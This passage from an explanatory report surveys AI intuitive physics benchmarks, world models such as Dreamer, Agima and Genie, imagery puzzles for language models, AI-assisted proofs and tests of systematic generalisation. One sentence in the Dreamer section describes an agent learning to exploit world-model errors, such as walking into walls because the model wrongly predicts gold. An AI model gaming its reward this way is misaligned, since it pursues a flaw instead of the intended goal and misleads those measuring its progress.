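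The three later restated the idea with other psychologists. In *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues point out that people consider a range of outcomes, which is how someone can tell that one ball *almost* knocked another into a goal.

People probably don't rely on simulation alone to predict how objects behave. Anyone can tell that a tightly closed bottle won't spill as it rolls downstairs, without working out how the water inside sloshes. But the proposal gave engineers a specific idea of what a machine might need, which was a list of objects with their positions and weights and a way to calculate what happens to them over time.

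### Networks that start from objects

DeepMind's interaction networks, which Battaglia and others published in 2016, followed this approach closely. The programmers supplied the list of objects, such as several balls with their positions, speeds and weights, so the system didn't have to find them in a picture. One small neural network estimated how one object affected another, and the system applied it to each interacting pair. A second network used the combined effects on each object to predict where it would be a moment later. Because the system used the same two networks for every object, it could train on a few balls and then handle more of them.

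In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues, also at DeepMind, built PLATO, a model whose training and testing were closer to an infant's experience. They trained it on video and gave it a violation-of-expectation test, but they still supplied the outline of every object in each frame. A comparable network that did not divide the scene into objects did worse. This result is consistent with Lake's view that learners benefit from starting with a concept of objects.

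The opposite approach was to learn directly from pixels. The block-tower network that Marcus criticized did this, but according to Lake and colleagues, it needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn one kind of judgment about towers of two to four cubes.

### Turning looking time into a score

Many video models train by predicting hidden parts of a video. Researchers can therefore play the start of a clip, compare the model's prediction with what comes next, and call the size of the error "surprise". At time $t$ it is

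$$S_t=\lVert \hat z_t-z_t\rVert_1$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the model's prediction of the next stretch of video and $z_t$ is what the video contains, both written as long lists of numbers. The double bars mean the sum of the differences between matching numbers in the two lists, ignoring minus signs. Averaging $S_t$ over a clip gives the clip's error $E$, and the score for a pair of clips is $E_{\text{impossible}}-E_{\text{possible}}$. A positive score counts as a correct answer, and guessing would be right half the time.

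The clips usually come in sets of four, so that the ending alone doesn't reveal whether the event is possible. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a silver ball rolling down a path. It is impossible for the ball to roll straight on if a brick obstacle blocks the path, or to swerve if the path is clear. Each ending therefore appears once as a possible event and once as an impossible one.

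Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, published averages that show what a typical pair looks like. On their tests of permanence, possible clips had an average error of 0.560, and the impossible clip of a pair exceeded its partner by about 0.008. So a typical pair works out as

$$0.568-0.560=+0.008$$

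and the model gets it right. The difference is only about 1.4% of the error itself. It is also half as large as the ordinary variation among possible clips, whose standard deviation was 0.016. A busy but possible scene can easily produce more error than a quiet impossible one, so the average error says little about a clip on its own. When researchers have to judge single clips, they do better with the highest error at any moment. On the same tests that was 0.61 for impossible clips and 0.577 for possible ones.

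### V-JEPA's 98% and a flaw in the test

Garrido and colleagues used these scores to test V-JEPA, a model from their employer, Meta. One part of V-JEPA, the encoder, turns patches of video into lists of numbers. During training, the computer hides large blocks of the video, and a second part of the model predicts the encoder's numbers for those blocks. Because the model doesn't have to predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves. The encoder could make prediction trivially easy by giving everything the same numbers. To help prevent this, the numbers to be predicted come from a second copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

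V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-made scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated test, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. A model that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did barely better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct footage still scored above 70% on each IntPhys property, although it replayed that footage for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. V-JEPA also equalled or beat online workers on IntPhys. Garrido's team concluded that a system can learn intuitive physics without hardwired *core knowledge*, the basic concepts of objects, space, number and agents that infants show very early.

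In November 2026, another Meta team found that visual noise in the IntPhys clips could reveal which ones were impossible. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* that the test's makers had produced some impossible clips by joining the start of one possible clip to the end of another, so that one ball could become two behind a screen. Each original clip had its own faint noise, one or two shades of grey out of 255, so the noise changed at the join, sometimes seconds before the screen fell. The team wrote a program that finds the first frame where the two clips in a pair differ and picks as impossible the one whose still background changes more at that point. The program was right on 99.8% of pairs without modelling objects or physics. Emmanuel Dupoux, who helped create IntPhys and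 co-wrote the V-JEPA study, was on the team.

They then removed only the change in noise. On the repaired test, three sizes of Meta's later model V-JEPA 2 scored between 58% and 69%. The best model, the team's own, fell from 99.4% to 70.8%. They did not rescore the original V-JEPA, but its earlier score of 98% is no longer good evidence of near-perfect intuitive physics. Psychologists have long had the same concern about looking time, because something other than the physics can drive the response.

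Part of the result still holds, because 70% on the repaired test's 6,480 pairs is far above what luck could produce. On GRASP, Garrido's team found that V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs about support and 75% about gravity, against 58% and 55% for untrained networks. On solidity and collisions, the team found no significant advantage over untrained networks. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) later reported 67% and 73% on GRASP as a whole for two sizes of V-JEPA. V-JEPA had learned some regularities about objects from video alone, but its knowledge was patchy.

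Even a correct score can come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the error there separately. In one pair the score was +0.069 at the violation but −0.017 over everything the model predicted, so the usual method would have recorded a failure. The opposite also happened, with a positive score overall but a negative one at the violation. Early in the training of one V-JEPA model, which learned from footage from cameras worn by young children, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. At that stage the model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either method. By the end of training, the two methods agreed on about 89% of pairs.

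### Language models overtake the video predictors

Bordes and colleagues designed IntPhys 2 to be harder. Its 1,416 videos show realistic scenes, many filmed by a moving virtual camera, and every violation of physics involves something hidden from view. Three people rated each video for plausibility after watching ten ordinary ones, and their majority verdict was right on 96.4% of the main set. Models from mid-2025 scored between 49% and 58%. V-JEPA 2 scored highest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best language model, scored just below 56%.

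Language models have improved a great deal since then. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from a public dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. These models judge one video at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. V-JEPA 2 and the team's own new models did no better than chance even on the easier paired version.

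The remaining gap to people is real but probably smaller than the apparent 19 points, because the human score of 96.4% is based on the majority of three votes. If the raters' errors were independent, individuals who were right about 89% of the time would produce that score.

V-JEPA 2 may also hold more of the relevant information than its prediction errors show. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained small extra networks, called probes, to read the answers to IntPhys 2 questions from a video model's internal numbers. With one type of probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 78%, and its score fell by 24 points when the frames were scrambled. But all the published scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test set had only 51 items. Simpler probes also found no such information, and the more complicated one may have learned part of the task itself instead of reading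 the answers from V-JEPA 2.

Villar-Corrales's team built another test, IntPhys-X, that requires both sight and hearing. Each question presents an event in one sense, and the test-taker chooses which of two options in the other sense matches it. In the last three tasks below, a clip first shows which sound goes with which action. Random guessing scores 50% on every task.

| Task (computer-made clips) | People | Best model |
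|---|---|---|
| Count the events | 98.7% | 74.2% |
| Match their timing | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Judge an object's size | 89.9% | 65.8% |
| Judge its material | 96.6% | 58.5% |
| Locate the sound | 94.5% | 52.6% |
| Match a sequence of lights and sounds | 90.3% | 66.1% |
| Work out where figures on a grid end up | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| Follow a ball hidden under one of three cups | 84.4% | 51.2% |

Some of the gap in timing may come from the input, since several models receive only a few frames a second. People's accuracy on the timing task fell to 72% when they saw two frames a second. Low frame rates can't explain why no model beat chance on the cups task, which requires following the order of the swaps and tracking the ball from sound alone.

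Gemini 4 Argon scored 79% for material on real recordings but only 58.5% on computer-made clips that were otherwise the same. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that such models recall how familiar objects usually sound instead of working out the answer from the clip.

### Why realistic video can show wrong physics

Models that generate video have to predict the future in full detail, but their predictions fall well short of matching real events. Saman Motamed and colleagues measured this with Physics-IQ, a benchmark described in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed real experiments with solids, fluids, light, magnets and heat, gave models the start of each video, and compared each model's continuation with what really happened. There is no human score, because people can't produce videos of what they predict. A score of 100% means the model's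 video matches the real one as closely as two recordings of the same experiment match each other. The best model scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora, whose videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, came last with about 10%.

Exact rankings on this test deserve some caution. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and revised 57.6% of its samples. When they compared six models on both versions, about one in four head-to-head results reversed.

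*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests video models on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, both pictures might show a box on the edge of a table, but in one the box sits a few millimetres further out, just far enough to fall. A model passes a pair only if it generates the right outcome for both pictures, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The best of the 11 models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3% of pairs. On simulated scenes, no model passed more than 5.3%.

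The main reason is that the models tended to generate the same outcome for both pictures. Among videos with a clear outcome, this happened on 72% of the realistic pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. The comparison with guessing is slightly harsh, because unclear videos counted as wrong and a random guess is never unclear. Luo's team avoided this problem in a second experiment by moving objects in equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point. All 11 models changed their outcome about as often on the other steps as on that one. Larger models and those with special training in physics did little better.

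When Luo and colleagues then told the models in words what would happen, Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. The model could usually draw a box falling or staying put, but it had not correctly predicted from the picture alone which would happen.

This makes sense because training pushes a generator towards videos that resemble real footage, and a box that wrongly stays on the table can look as real as one that falls. The overhang that determines whether the box falls covers a few pixels, while texture, lighting and the general style of movement fill the rest of the frame. A model can therefore become very good at almost everything a viewer notices and still miss the detail that determines what happens next.

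### Answering in words and predicting what happens next

Language models that read images did far better on the same pictures. Asked to name the outcome, Gemini 4 Argon got 87.3% of the realistic pairs right, compared with 31.3% for the best video generator. It still made many mistakes near the tipping point. When Luo's team let it write code to measure distances in the image, it got 93.3% of those pairs right and more than 99% of a separate series of simulated pictures. Once it had measured the scene accurately, it had little trouble with the physics, and adding a physics engine to calculate the motion changed only 4 of its 761 predictions.

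That helps to explain why AI does well on some physics tests but less well on others. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini solved every problem on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Yet in *TriPhysBench* (2026), a test of physical questions that a robot might face, the best of six models averaged about 0.50 out of 1. The six included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are not the strongest models now available, so the figure may be out of date. But the tasks also differ in an important way, because an exam question usually states the masses, angles and speeds, while a robot has to work them out from what it sees.

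A good answer in words is evidence of physical understanding, and on the Flip Test it was much better evidence than a good-looking video. But answering well is a different ability from following events as they unfold, as the three cups show. Similarly, infants whose looking suggests that they understand hidden objects fail to search for them in the right place.

### What robots add

Robots can test physical prediction more directly, because they act on their predictions. Meta's researchers used fewer than 62 hours of robot video to teach V-JEPA 2 how an arm's movements change a scene. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the model then planned movements for real robot arms without training on the particular tasks. V-JEPA 2 can do this yet score no better than chance on IntPhys 2 because moving an arm towards a goal takes short-term predictions about mostly visible objects, whereas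 IntPhys 2 is all about objects that have gone out of sight.

Two video generators designed for robotics scored near the bottom on the Flip Test, passing 8.0% and 6.3% of pairs. A robot that puts a cup down near the edge of a table needs to predict whether the cup will stay there. It can correct small errors by watching the cup as it lets go, but it can't undo a push that has already sent the cup over the edge.

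AI models also struggle to estimate the size, distance and orientation of objects in a video. Even the best models rarely beat chance on a test of this called QuantiPhy, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. A household robot needs such estimates to use less force on an egg than on a butternut squash.

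## Can AI imagine scenes, events and ideas it has not met?

People use "imagination" for two abilities. One is picturing a scene or event that isn't in front of them, such as a beach they have never visited or the traffic they would meet on another road. The other is having an idea that nobody has had. Researchers can test the first by checking whether the imagined scene is coherent and helps in deciding what to do. The second is harder to test, because someone has to compare the idea with everything people already knew.

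### Scenes in fragments

Hassabis was studying the first ability before he co-founded DeepMind. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) compared five people who had amnesia and damage to both hippocampi with ten people of similar age, education and IQ who had no amnesia.

Each person received ten short cues. Seven were ordinary settings, such as a beach, a museum or a pub, and three were plausible events in the person's future, such as next Christmas. The researchers told everyone to invent something new rather than describe a memory, and to report as much as they could of what they saw, heard and felt. They scored each description for overall richness from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the comparison group 45.1.

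The patients' imagined scenes were also fragmented. After each cue, participants chose statements that fitted what they had imagined, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images". The patients averaged 0.10 on an index of spatial coherence based on these choices, while the other participants averaged 3.68.

The researchers concluded that the hippocampus may supply the spatial setting that holds the details of a scene together. Forgetting the task doesn't explain the result, because the patients had a reminder of the cue throughout and did not repeat themselves. They didn't seem to lack material either, since one patient did no better when the researchers gave him relevant pictures, sounds and smells.

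Five patients is a small group, and one of them, P01, imagined scenes as well as anyone. To look for an explanation, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, studied a second patient with a similar profile. Both had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, but brain scans showed activity in the remaining tissue, which may have been enough for P01 to imagine scenes. A later review, *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, reports that many other patients with hippocampal damage have severe trouble imagining future or fictional events. But some studies found patients who could still imagine the future, and in 2012 researchers disagreed about whether the hippocampus is necessary for imagination.

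In 2017, ten years after the amnesia study, Hassabis and colleagues applied its findings to machines. Their paper treats imagination as recombining familiar elements in order to plan. It compares the hippocampus to the maze-generating networks of the time, because both combine separate parts into one coherent scene. This account suggests checking whether the parts of a machine's imagined scene fit together and whether the machine can act on what it has imagined.

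### How Dreamer practises inside its own model

In 2017 Sébastien Racanière and others at DeepMind introduced "imagination-augmented agents", which predicted the results of possible actions before choosing one. One of their tests was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

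A family of programs called Dreamer uses imagination differently, as a place to practise. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described the third version. Three neural networks do the work. A world model predicts what will happen, an "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Training goes through these steps:

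1. **Encode.** The world model turns the current image $x_t$ into a compact code $z_t$.
2. **Remember.** It keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, which it updates from the previous summary, the previous code and the action just taken.
3. **Predict.** From the summary alone, it guesses the code of the next image, $\hat z_t$. It also predicts the reward $r_t$ and whether the game will go on.
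4. **Correct.** The computer compares these guesses with what really happened and adjusts the network. It also makes the network rebuild the original image from the code, so that the code can't leave out too much.
5. **Imagine.** Starting from a stored moment of real play, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts the code and reward that follow. The actor responds to that prediction as if it were real, and so on for a short stretch of imagined play.
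6. **Improve.** The critic learns to estimate the rewards in these imagined stretches, and the actor learns to favour actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

The third step makes the fifth possible. The world model can predict the next code without the next image, so the program can keep running when the game is switched off.

An imagined stretch is only 16 steps long, and many rewards come later than that. Dreamer therefore combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates:

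$$R_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}\right)$$

Here $R_t$ is the estimated total reward from step $t$ onwards, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and $c_t$ is 1 if play continues and 0 if it ends. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much $R_t$ relies on the imagined sequence rather than the critic. At the last imagined step there is no sequence left, so $R_t$ is just the critic's estimate. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% of its value, but Dreamer could not take it into account without the critic.

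Dreamer imagines sequences of codes rather than pictures, although its designers can convert the codes into video to inspect them. It uses imagination only during training. When it plays for real, it takes the actor's choice directly, without looking ahead, whereas a person planning a holiday uses imagination while deciding.

Practising this way, and with the same settings for every task, Dreamer beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds without human examples in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks and make tools from them. Reaching a diamond takes a long chain of steps with little reward on the way.

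### Learning from recordings alone

The 2023 version of Dreamer alternated between imagined and real play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed the real play in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their program, Dreamer 4, trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play without playing the game itself. It first learned to predict the recordings, then learned to copy the players' actions and predict rewards, and finally practised within its own predictions.

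Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 new games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. A rival program built on one of Google's vision-language models, trained to copy the same players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of games, or about seven. No earlier program had found diamonds by learning from recordings alone, but Dreamer 4 remained far below experienced human players, who need about 20 minutes on average to find them.

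Dreamer 4 did better after practicing in imagined play than when it had only copied people, and it improved more on the harder items.

Hafner's team tested the imagined world directly by having a person play inside it. The player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while Dreamer 4 generated every frame in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player succeeded at 14 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. One reason for the lower score was that after the player placed a few blocks of a wall, the earlier model would fill in large structures the player hadn't built. But Dreamer 4's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

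In one experiment, Dreamer 4 combined controls learned in one Minecraft landscape with scenery learned in two others, a combination that was not in its training data. The researchers gave it videos of the ordinary landscape, the Overworld, and of two strange ones, the lava-filled Nether and the End, but included the players' key presses only for the Overworld. The model then had to predict what key presses would do in the other two. Its predictions improved by between three quarters and four fifths as much as they would have with key presses for every video.

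Dreamer 4 could not do the same with scenery it had never seen. When the researchers trained a model only on Overworld videos and started it in the Nether, its predictions were poor. A person seeing the Nether for the first time couldn't predict everything either, but would probably guess that the walls are solid and the lava is dangerous. So Dreamer 4 recombined familiar elements, as Hassabis and colleagues had said imagination should, but those elements came from one game.

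*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that when a program practises in imagination, small prediction errors add up over the imagined sequence and distort what it learns. The actor may even learn to exploit these errors. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that walking into a wall produces gold, the actor will learn to walk into walls.

### Picturing the result before a move

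*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, describes Agima, a model that handles both text and images. Before it acts, Agima proposes an action, generates a picture of the likely result, and uses that picture to choose its next action. The 2017 paper described a separate controller that would query a model of the world, whereas Agima uses one network for both jobs.

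The researchers trained Agima on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four. It saw the real board only once every five moves and relied on pictures it generated itself in between. Agima solved 40% of the puzzles. A version that had the same training but generated only actions solved 2%.

The researchers tested whether Agima benefits from what its pictures show or only from the extra computation by replacing the pictures with others while it was choosing its moves. They ran the test in Sokoban, Pacman, a maze, and PushT, a task in which the player slides a T-shaped block into place.

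| Pictures available to the model between real views | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Plain grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| The last real view, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| What would really have happened | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

The results with grey images and from the version that never had pictures are together good evidence that Agima was using what it imagined. The grey images alone would not be enough, because any model that has learned to expect useful pictures will do badly without them. The last row shows that Agima's imagination fell short mainly in Pacman, where the ghosts react to the player and perfect pictures more than doubled its score. In Sokoban, perfect pictures hardly helped, so most of its failures came from choosing bad moves.

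Accuracy over time was also a problem for Agima. When it was shown the real board only every ten moves, its success rate in Sokoban fell from 40% to 15%. The researchers also trained it further by rewarding it for solving puzzles, without telling it how to organise its imagination. It then began to imagine a single plan, and imagined another only when it predicted that the first would fail.

Using four boxes instead of two is a modest step beyond the training data, since the walls, boxes and pushes were all familiar. But the complete puzzles were new, and picturing them helped the AI solve them.

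### Worlds that people can walk around in

Dreamer and Agima imagine a few games, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models start from a written description of almost anything. One prompt for the latest version, on the company's *Genie 4* page, describes a landscape made entirely of stained glass, with a river of blue glass and mountains of stacked panels, that the viewer can move through. Nobody has filmed such a place, so the model has to combine what it has learned about glass and about landscapes, which is imagination in the constructive sense of the 2017 paper.

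Keeping such a world consistent from one minute to the next has been harder than making it look good. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that this is because the model creates the world frame by frame, 24 times a second, from the description and the user's movements, without a map or three-dimensional plan. If the user walks back to a house, the model has to redraw it from its record of earlier frames, and small errors accumulate. Other methods build an explicit three-dimensional representation, which keeps the house in place, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter say the resulting worlds are less dynamic.

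Progress was quick at first. Genie 2 (2024) could in theory run for up to 60 seconds but often lost consistency much sooner, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. Genie 3 (August 2025) stayed largely consistent for several minutes and could retain details for up to a minute. In one example, the trees beside a building looked the same each time they came back into view.

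Google opened Genie 4 to some of its paying subscribers on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The model adds sound and lets users change the generated world as they explore by describing what they want. Google DeepMind calls it its most realistic world model, but it supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, less than Genie 3. The company also warns that details and whole objects can drift or change, more so as a session goes on or the user moves around.

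Those figures come from the developer. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) independently tested Genie 3 and its rivals, though it appeared before Genie 4. Genie 3 had the best score for memory in first-person view, 72 out of 100. Following the user's commands was a separate skill. LingBot-World scored 91 for responding to actions but only 44 for memory, so it went where the user steered but often failed to preserve the scene. Of all the qualities tested, memory declined most sharply as sessions grew longer.

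Most such tests stop at about 60 seconds. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) extends them to three minutes, with repeated visits to the same places, because shorter tests can't show whether a world lasts.

The amnesic patients' scenes also had many recognisable parts that were poorly connected. The resemblance is loose, because a generated world can be coherent at any one moment and go wrong only later, whereas the patients' scenes were fragmentary from the start. But in both cases, counting the details would make the result seem better than it is.

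These worlds could in principle also be used for planning. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had another DeepMind program, SIMA, pursue goals inside Genie 3's worlds. Genie 3 received SIMA's movements but not its goals, so it could not just generate video of SIMA succeeding regardless of its movements. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind shows an early robotics example in which Gemini writes the steps of a task and Genie 4 renders them. This is a weaker test because the captions specify what should happen next, and good-looking video can still contain bad physics.

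### Mental pictures without pictures

Language models usually answer in words, but psychologists long assumed that some puzzles can't be solved that way. In one, devised by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah in 1989, you imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the middle of its base. Most people who manage it picture an umbrella.

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave 60 puzzles of this kind to 100 people and a range of language models. They wrote 48 of the puzzles themselves, so those could not have been in the models' training data. They scored each answer out of 5.

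| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |

The top three models' leads over people are unlikely to be luck. The lead of o3, an OpenAI model, is less certain because it misses the stricter threshold McCarty and Morales set to account for their many comparisons. Older models and models with downloadable weights did much worse.

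Two further results suggest that the models were not using anything like a picture. GPT-5 scored only 2.04 when limited to minimal written reasoning, so it relied heavily on words. And when o3 had to generate an image at each step and consult it, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. The image generator may have been at fault, since such programs often make mistakes when they combine shapes, and a wrong image could have misled the model.

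That doesn't mean the models cheated. Between 1% and 4% of people report having no mental images (aphantasia), yet they do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks, and they often say they work things out in words. McCarty and Morales argue that imagery tasks may not require a mental picture at all. Their results support this for their own puzzles, where the instructions are verbal and the letters' shapes are easy to describe. People did show one strength the models lacked, in that they answered "I don't know" in some form 54 times and the models never did.

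Words are less useful for an irregular stack of cubes. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) used a classic mental rotation test, in which the test-taker sees one stack and three others, then picks which of the three could not be a rotated version of the first. People got about 79% right in an earlier study. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 50%, where guessing would give 33%.

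Hayashi and Hirata then connected the model to software that could turn each stack by any amount and send back a picture, so the model no longer had to imagine the rotation. This should have solved the problem if the only difficulty had been holding the shape in mind and turning it. But over ten runs the model scored between 50% and 62.5%. It used the software to inspect the stacks, then reasoned in words about how many cubes each had and where they stuck out. Hayashi and Hirata never saw it turn one stack until it matched another and confirm the match.

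When the model was allowed to reset all the stacks to a standard position, so that matching ones looked identical, it scored up to 97.5%. It could therefore spot the odd one out once the stacks were lined up for it, but it could not work out how much one view differed from another and correct for the difference. Newer models may do better, and the test covers only one kind of picture. Still, the two studies are consistent with each other. Language models can imagine well what they can put into words, but they do worse when they have to work from the shape itself.

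### Ideas that nobody has had

Hassabis and colleagues also discussed the second kind of imagination in their 2017 paper. They wrote that "perhaps the hardest challenge for AI research" was to build an agent that could plan at several levels, be truly creative, and find "solutions to challenges that currently elude even the human mind". They thought that this would grow out of the same ability to recombine familiar parts.

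Mathematics offers an unusually clean test of whether AI can come up with ideas it has not met, because people have written down which problems they can't solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about the limits of computation. For many problems of finding the best arrangement, such as how best to split a network in two, computers can quickly find an answer that is provably close to the best. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than the standard methods is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems known. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was also made with AI.

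A machine might solve an old problem without a new idea, by applying known methods to more cases than a person would have the patience to check. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version that a computer can check line by line. This check establishes that the proof is correct, but only people who know the field, such as Moshkovitz, can judge whether it is original.

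Even a new construction by a machine is made of old mathematics, as human proofs are. Hassabis and his co-authors described human imagination as this kind of recombination, so if it counts as imagination in a person, it should also count in a machine.

A stronger reservation is that people chose the questions. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859 and Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and deciding what to ask was a creative act in both cases. A famous conjecture also has a clear test of success, unlike a story, a design or a new field of research. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can invent ways to reach a goal someone else has set, but much weaker evidence that it can find a goal worth pursuing.

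## Can AI reason about problems unlike those it was trained on?

Critics of neural networks doubted that a network could learn from examples to understand new combinations of familiar words. A person who understands a few words and the ways of combining them can understand combinations that nobody has ever used. This ability is much more basic than producing a famous proof, but it is also evidence that a machine can reason.

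### John loves the girl

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that you never meet a native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl but can't say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. A tourist relying on a phrase book lacks it, and could learn the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry in a phrase book is independent of the others.

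Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that the two sentences have the same parts in a different arrangement, so anyone who knows the parts and the rule for arranging them can understand both. They believed that thoughts work the same way, and concluded that a mind must contain representations with parts and process them according to how the parts are arranged.

The networks of the 1980s had no obvious way to do this. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary by switching on three units, one for John as the one who acts, one for loving and one for Mary as the one acted on. Adding the belief that Bill hates Sally switches on three more. The same six units would be on if the beliefs were that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Engineers could add a unit for each combination, such as "John as the lover of Mary", but then the network would need roughly as many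 units as there are sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that engineers could make a network behave like an ordinary computer that manipulates symbols. But they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. The interesting test of their view is therefore whether a network can become systematic without built-in symbols.

Marcus shared their concern about structure. He doubted that the networks of 2018 could represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary", and so tell who is leaving whom. He also claimed that networks only interpolate between training examples. That is a separate claim, because a network could treat sentences as structured and still fail on anything far from its training data.

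### A new verb

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment. Their test, SCAN, has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. A network reads a command and writes out the actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", it has to work out three things:

1. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, so the first half becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.
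2. "Thrice" repeats the action, so the second half becomes WALK WALK WALK.
3. "And" puts the halves in order, giving LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on just 4% of the commands, fewer than 900 examples, was enough for about 93% accuracy.

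Networks did much worse when the test differed systematically from the training. Those trained on sequences of up to 22 actions had to produce sequences of 24 to 48, and the best network scored 20.8% on average. Its score rose to 60.2% when it was given the correct length of each answer, so stopping in the wrong place explained only some of its errors.

In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, alongside every kind of command for walking, running and looking. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and they failed almost completely. According to *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the networks' internal representation of "jump" did not resemble those of the verbs they knew, so what they had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

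Researchers disagreed about how much this proved. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so a high score may prove less than it seems to. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) mentions that convolutional networks, a different type, did better, but that their mistakes were not systematic, as if they had not fully learned any of the rules.

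The comparison with people also has the same weakness as the DQN comparison. People have met thousands of verbs, nearly all of which can be used with "twice". A network that has seen one verb only in isolation has little in its training to indicate that the verb combines with other words.

### Practice at recombining

Training can give networks the experience of new words that they may lack. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 100,000 miniature languages in turn, each with its own randomly generated rules. In every language, the network received some worked examples and had to interpret new combinations. Because the meanings of the words kept changing, memorising them didn't help,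 and the network could improve only by getting better at working out a language from its examples.

Lake and Baroni then gave the same unfamiliar language to the network and to 25 people. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words worked on their neighbours:

- "dax fep" is red red red, because "fep" repeats the word before it three times.
- "wif blicket dax" is green red green, because "blicket" alternates its neighbours.
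- "dax kiki lug" is blue red, because "kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side.

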